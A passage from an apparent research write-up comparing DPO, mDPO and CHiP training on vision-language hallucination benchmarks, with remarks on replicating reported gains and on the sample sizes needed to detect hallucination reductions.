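| Training | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate (%) | HallusionBench accuracy (%) | POPE accuracy (%) |
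|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0 | 47.7 | 84.4 |
| DPO | 37.5 | 55.6 | 83.0 |
| mDPO | 49.8 | 47.3 | 83.3 |
| CHiP | 34.0 | 52.0 | 82.6 |

mDPO's image comparison brought almost no benefit here, whereas Liu and colleagues had found it much better than DPO on AMBER's questions. The data and benchmarks differ, so this is not a direct contradiction, but it does suggest that mDPO's advantage depends on the setup. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, DPO lowered the MMHal-Bench rate from 18.1 to 11.5 per cent, a difference of about six questions.

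*PRPO* (2026) lists PAPO's gains over GRPO as 1.1 points on the 3B model and 0.7 on the 7B model, smaller than the 2.0 and 2.9 in the original PAPO paper. The two papers use somewhat different benchmarks, which measure reasoning rather than hallucination. If the *PRPO* figures come from PAPO's released models, they show only whether the evaluation can be repeated, not whether the training can be.

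The less a model hallucinates, the more captions it takes to detect the same relative improvement. An unpaired test needs about 385 captions from each version of the model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the hallucination rate from 50 to 40 per cent, and about 3,200 from each to have the same chance of detecting a fall from 10 to 8 per cent.
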